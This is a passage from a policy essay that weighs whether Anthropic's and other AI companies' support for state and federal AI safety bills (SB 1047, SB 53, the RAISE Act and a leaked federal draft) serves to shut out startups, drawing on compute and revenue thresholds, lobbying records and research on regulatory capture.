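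Cimino's statement addressed criticisms about preemption, the power to block models, the level of risk that counts as catastrophic, and updates. Anthropic answered the startup objection more directly elsewhere. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, said of the $500 million revenue threshold that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars, and that a handful of promising startups could arguably meet the threshold. According to *分散还是集中？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Dario Amodei had argued in August, before the leak, that the policies Anthropic supports slow the frontier laboratories and favor smaller competitors, and had pointed to SB 53's exemptions. That is a fair description of SB 53, but it is less obviously true of a bill with a threshold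 ten times lower.

### Who can move the line

Even a well-placed threshold protects startups only while it stays where it is. The policy analyst Dean Ball made this argument against SB 1047 in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, where he imagined working at the new state agency that the bill, as then drafted, would have created. If no catastrophe arrives, the agency's staff have little to do except file safety paperwork, and they want to justify their budget. Meanwhile parents begin homeschooling their children with the models the agency oversees, and California's powerful teachers' unions complain to legislators. So the staff reexamine the paperwork, decide that the developer's assurances fall short, and perhaps sue. Grateful legislators give them more people and more authority.

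Ball's story is hypothetical, but it drew on a real weakness in the June text, which gave the agency power over the fine-tuning threshold. One reader answered that having no agency could be worse, because after a scandal politicians would write new rules in a panic, under the same bad incentives. The reader argued that modest rules passed earlier might prevent that.

California's legislators have since sided with Ball on the narrower question of who should control the thresholds. SB 1047's August amendments removed the agency from the bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the final version only requires the Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommendations each year, starting in 2027.

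That protects startups from an ambitious regulator, but it also means nobody can update the law quickly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that under the company's draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and that only Congress could strengthen the rules, because the draft would also override state safety laws. Anthropic's own framework had called for an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

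Leaving the threshold to legislators doesn't keep it fixed in practice either. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that dates from the early 1970s and would be around $80,000 if it had kept up with inflation. The rule now covers smaller transactions in real terms because Congress left the number unchanged, even though it never voted for that expansion. A compute threshold tightens in the same way, but faster, so an entrant needs the legislature to raise it in order to remain exempt.

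The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 is some evidence for Ball's general worry, since it came about a year after SB 53 became law. But a company the law already covered pushed for the change, which doesn't fit his account. Anthropic's framework also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. That would bring back something like SB 1047's performance clause, and with it Neil Chilson's objection that such a clause takes away the cheapest way for a challenger to compete.

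### Startups that build on other people's models

Many startups depend on a supplier for their base model, like the firm that fine-tuned a model for hospital records. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two examples Sacks gave in July 2026, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor. He said both had taken the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data.

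Whether suppliers keep publishing open-weight models depends partly on the legal consequences of doing so. SB 1047 could have forbidden a release, which is why its critics worried so much about these models. SB 53 lets a developer publish a model's parameters as long as it also publishes the required reports. It is still somewhat unclear whether the original developer must issue a new report when someone else substantially modifies the model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. *More on SB 53* proposed a one-sentence fix.

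Anthropic's framework would give a supplier more to fear, because its possible remedies include stopping a developer from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restricting access to models already in use. A company that has published its model's parameters could not restrict access to them, so its lawyers might advise against publishing at all. According to Gao, Amodei replies that open-weight models don't cure the concentration of power, because they give the advantage to whoever has the most chips. He may be right about the balance of power among the largest companies, but Cursor needs a good model that it can modify, and it has far fewer chips than the companies that train such models.

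### Reaching the frontier

A company trying to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic would now need roughly 10^27 FLOP. That would cost $700 million at Clark's 2024 price, and $175 million even at a quarter of that price. Any exemption based on FLOP or training cost that covered this company would also cover the leaders.

A revenue threshold can go on exempting entrants for a while. Under SB 53, a challenger funded by investors rather than sales could train the best model in the world and still owe only the short report and the other lighter duties. Anthropic's framework would cover that challenger once its research spending passed $1 billion a year, which is about what the handful of rich startups WIRED described would be spending.

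Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) gives a more reassuring answer, that regulated industries still have plenty of competition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell jokes that San Francisco's sandwich shops face more rules than its AI laboratories do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant doesn't take $700 million. For a company that must raise that much, paperwork is a small expense and delay is the greater danger. Anthropic's draft would let a court suspend a model for an initial 45 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An established laboratory could keep selling its other models during the suspension, but a challenger might have nothing else to sell.

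## Does the companies' conduct fit the charge?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, a 2024 bill they could have supported if they wanted safety law as a barrier to competitors. The leading AI companies have split over later bills, with Anthropic usually in favor.

### Who backed and who fought each bill

| Bill | In favor | Opposed or critical | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Elon Musk and xAI; Anthropic, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the trade group TechNet, Andreessen Horowitz | Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
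| SB 53, California | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted federal or European commitments to count instead | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Anthropic and OpenAI, once it had become law | Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president support | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| Evaluator bill, Massachusetts | Anthropic | Google, OpenAI | Proposed in the state Senate in 2026 |
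| Anthropic's federal draft | Anthropic | David Sacks, and many safety advocates | Politico published it on October 16, 2026 |

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 early and unusually strongly. Lovely (2024) reports in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that OpenAI took no public position until mid-August 2024, when it argued that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but would prefer a national law. TechNet, which fought the bill, had OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as members, although Anthropic ended up supporting the bill.

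Anthropic first wrote a letter offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. It mainly asked the legislature to remove most enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred. Each developer would write its own safety plan and share liability for a catastrophe if the plan's failure to meet best practice contributed to it. After the legislature adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, the company announced measured support. It argued that serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted that the market or Congress would deal with it (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*).

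Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his part in SB 1047 and SB 53 in a long post in December 2026. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, translates the post in full. Amodei wrote that he had drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047 and most of the letter proposing amendments, and had phoned the governor to repeat the company's position. He said Anthropic had also prepared an early draft that contributed to SB 53. The final law was weaker than that draft, he wrote, because its sponsor needed at least one other large AI company to support the bill or stay neutral.

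After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. SB 53 has no such requirement, so complying with the Massachusetts bill would cost Anthropic much more.

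### Would a company fight its own moat?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the fight over SB 1047 had answered the capture charge. Many opponents had called the bill a plot by the big AI companies, but then three of the biggest opposed it, which he said proved those opponents "exactly wrong". Mowshowitz had pointed to the same opposition when defending the bill. The reasoning is that OpenAI's lobbyists and lawyers understand its interests and would have noticed if SB 1047 was likely to protect it from competitors.

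This is strong evidence that the leading companies were not jointly behind the bill. Their opposition also seems sincere. According to Amodei, the large companies detested SB 1047 far more than most legislation. Anthropic organized an effort to soften their opposition and thought it had nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict.

A company's opposition to a law shows only that it expects the law to hurt it overall. Suppose a law would cost an established company $50 million in compliance and legal risk, but protect $20 million of its profits by keeping out rivals. The company would oppose the law even though it keeps rivals out. So while the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is good evidence about their motives, it is weak evidence about how the bill would have affected startups.

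It also can't clear Anthropic, which supported the bill. A company can gain from a rule that its peers oppose if the rule costs it less than it costs them. Anthropic already had a written safety policy of roughly the kind SB 1047 required, so a legal duty to have one would have cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. That would raise rivals' costs, but those rivals were Google and Meta. The two frontier developers that supported the bill were Anthropic, which had about 500 employees at the time, and Musk's xAI, which was barely a year old. They were also the two youngest, which is odd if the bill's purpose was to keep newcomers out.

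Anthropic is no longer a small challenger. Fortune reported in August 2026 that its annual revenue was running at $65 billion and that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Its support for regulation in 2026 therefore deserves more suspicion than its support in 2024 did.

A company may oppose one bill while hoping for a friendlier one. Altman asked Congress for federal licensing in 2023, and OpenAI could oppose a California bill the next year without changing its mind. But a company that asks for a federal law it doesn't expect Congress to pass may want no law at all. Lovely was skeptical of the industry's preference for federal rules. TechNet and other associations argued that Washington was already dealing with AI safety, at a time when Republicans were promising to block meaningful federal legislation.

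The kind of regulation matters too. Under a licensing law, an official can turn newcomers away, which helps established companies. Liability instead lets injured people or the attorney general sue, and the company with the most customers and money is the obvious one to sue. SB 1047 relied heavily on lawsuits, so OpenAI's opposition to it doesn't show how the company would respond to a licensing law. Anthropic had asked California to rely more on liability and less on enforcement before harm occurs, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use licensing to keep newcomers out.

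### The investors who spoke for startups

The most intense campaign against SB 1047 came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that presented itself as the champion of "little tech". Its founders and partners argued that the bill would burden start-ups. Meta also opposed the bill, even though its own Yann LeCun said, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

Lovely cited the thresholds in reply. He also pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. The firm had also recently backed Fei-Fei Li's startup. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would devastate open-source AI.

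Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and smaller AI companies, which makes its motives as hard to read as Anthropic's. It would have opposed SB 1047 if it expected the bill to hurt either startups or OpenAI. Its best argument concerned open-weight models, but its opposition is weak evidence about whether the bill would have favored large or small companies.

Other opponents had more influence with the governor. Alexander names the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, and notes that Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. Alexander's account, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, shows that opponents of AI regulation had at least as much access to the governor as the companies accused of capturing it, though not that Conway's money bought the veto.

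### Amodei and Sacks, August 2026

The argument about motives became personal that August. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei replied on X.

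Amodei pointed to the thresholds that exempt smaller companies and wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He thought regulation could result in regulatory capture or check corporate power, depending on what it contains.

Sacks answered that any regulatory agency for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Jeremy Kahn, who reported the exchange for Fortune, mostly sided with Amodei. He accepted that large companies can probably comply with rules more easily, but thought the public was still better off with food safety rules and driving licences than without them. He also noted that some Chinese rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones.

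Approval queues would be a real drawback. But if Amodei's thresholds mean that only the largest companies need approval, a queue delays the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. A challenger that had just crossed the threshold would still suffer. The objection also assumes that models need approval before release. SB 53 doesn't require that, and Anthropic's own bill, which leaked two months later, went so far in the other direction that safety advocates were furious.

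### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Sacks objected to the draft's low compute threshold. The safety advocates' complaints were about what would happen to companies above it.

The draft would have independent evaluators check those companies and their models for catastrophic risk. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. The companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

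An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. To block the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

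According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

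The draft would also preempt, or override, state laws on the same subjects, including the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would preempt much the same laws. Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only four months earlier, the company had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

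Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research, but he thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

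Anthropic had some reason to be afraid, because in June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model. A company with that experience might well want a judge to review decisions by officials who dislike it.

This is a different kind of self-interest from the one in the ladder-pulling charge. A company that wants to keep startups out needs a regulator with the power to stop them, but Anthropic's draft gave the regulator very little power to stop anyone. A startup above the threshold could hire the same undemanding evaluators and insist on the same court hearing as Anthropic. It would also benefit from preemption, perhaps more than Anthropic would, since a small legal department has more trouble following the laws of several states. This kind of self-interest would harm the people whom a dangerous model might hurt.

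Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right about the draft. A law can cover many companies and still have little power over the most dangerous models, in which case startups would be doing paperwork that makes nobody safer.

### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended its draft bill as a set of "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said that preemption should be narrow, even "scalpel-like", and promised that the company would rewrite the text to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that didn't limit regulation by either the states or the federal government.

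Cimino argued that the power to block models was so large that it needed protection against abuse, though he agreed that the bar for using it couldn't be so high that nobody ever did. He said the damage and casualty figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz called the reply on preemption better than standing by the text but still unacceptable. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, and he thought Anthropic was "choosing to prioritize their business interests".

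Amodei went further in December, after Bullock wrote that people should now judge Anthropic by its actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language and that he had not read the result himself. In the full post, he took responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad.

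He did defend the use of courts, arguing that an agency free to block any model may never develop a careful process and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter. He acknowledged that this position looks self-serving. The argument is plausible for an agency with good information of its own. But under the draft, Commerce would depend heavily on an evaluator the developer had chosen and paid, and a judge can't make up for evidence the evaluator never collected.

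In the post, Anthropic also committed to supporting mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. These measures would mainly burden companies at the frontier. If Anthropic lobbies for them as hard as it says it will, that will be better evidence about its motives than anything it has written.

Many readers reacted mainly to how much of the drafting Amodei had done. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) collected angry replies, some accusing him of trying to suppress open-weight models that threatened his business. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, posted six steps to regulatory capture: chief executives draft laws, they fund politicians, the politicians pass the laws, regulators receive broad discretion, the industry shapes how they use it, and consumers suffer. He put AI at about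 the third step.

Amodei's post is good evidence for Massie's first step, and so for the claim that AI companies help write their own rules. But Anthropic's proposals have tended to reduce the discretion that Massie's fourth step requires. In 2024 the company asked California for less enforcement before harm occurs, and in 2026 it proposed requiring the Commerce Department to go to court.

### What researchers have found about AI lobbying

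In a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy and reviewed other evidence of how companies influence it in the United States. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Rules that favor incumbents could fall into the third category, but the first two describe the campaign against SB 1047 better than they describe a company pulling up a ladder.

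Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. These counts show which channels the experts think of first, but don't measure how much any channel changed a law.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances in news coverage of what they count as mechanisms of capture. The most common were influencing public debate and knowledge, and avoiding existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition or interpreting them in strained ways. Their definition is broad, and news coverage includes only what reporters uncover. Even so, companies escaping rules featured more prominently in their findings than companies seeking them.

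*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower idea that companies win by flooding regulators with technical information. The researchers gathered 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law.

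Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. That is a fair reading, but a company that can call the governor directly has less need to cite sources in a public comment. Amodei wrote that for every opinion article he published in a major newspaper, he did many similar things in private that took just as much of his time. None of that private work would appear in a collection of public comments.
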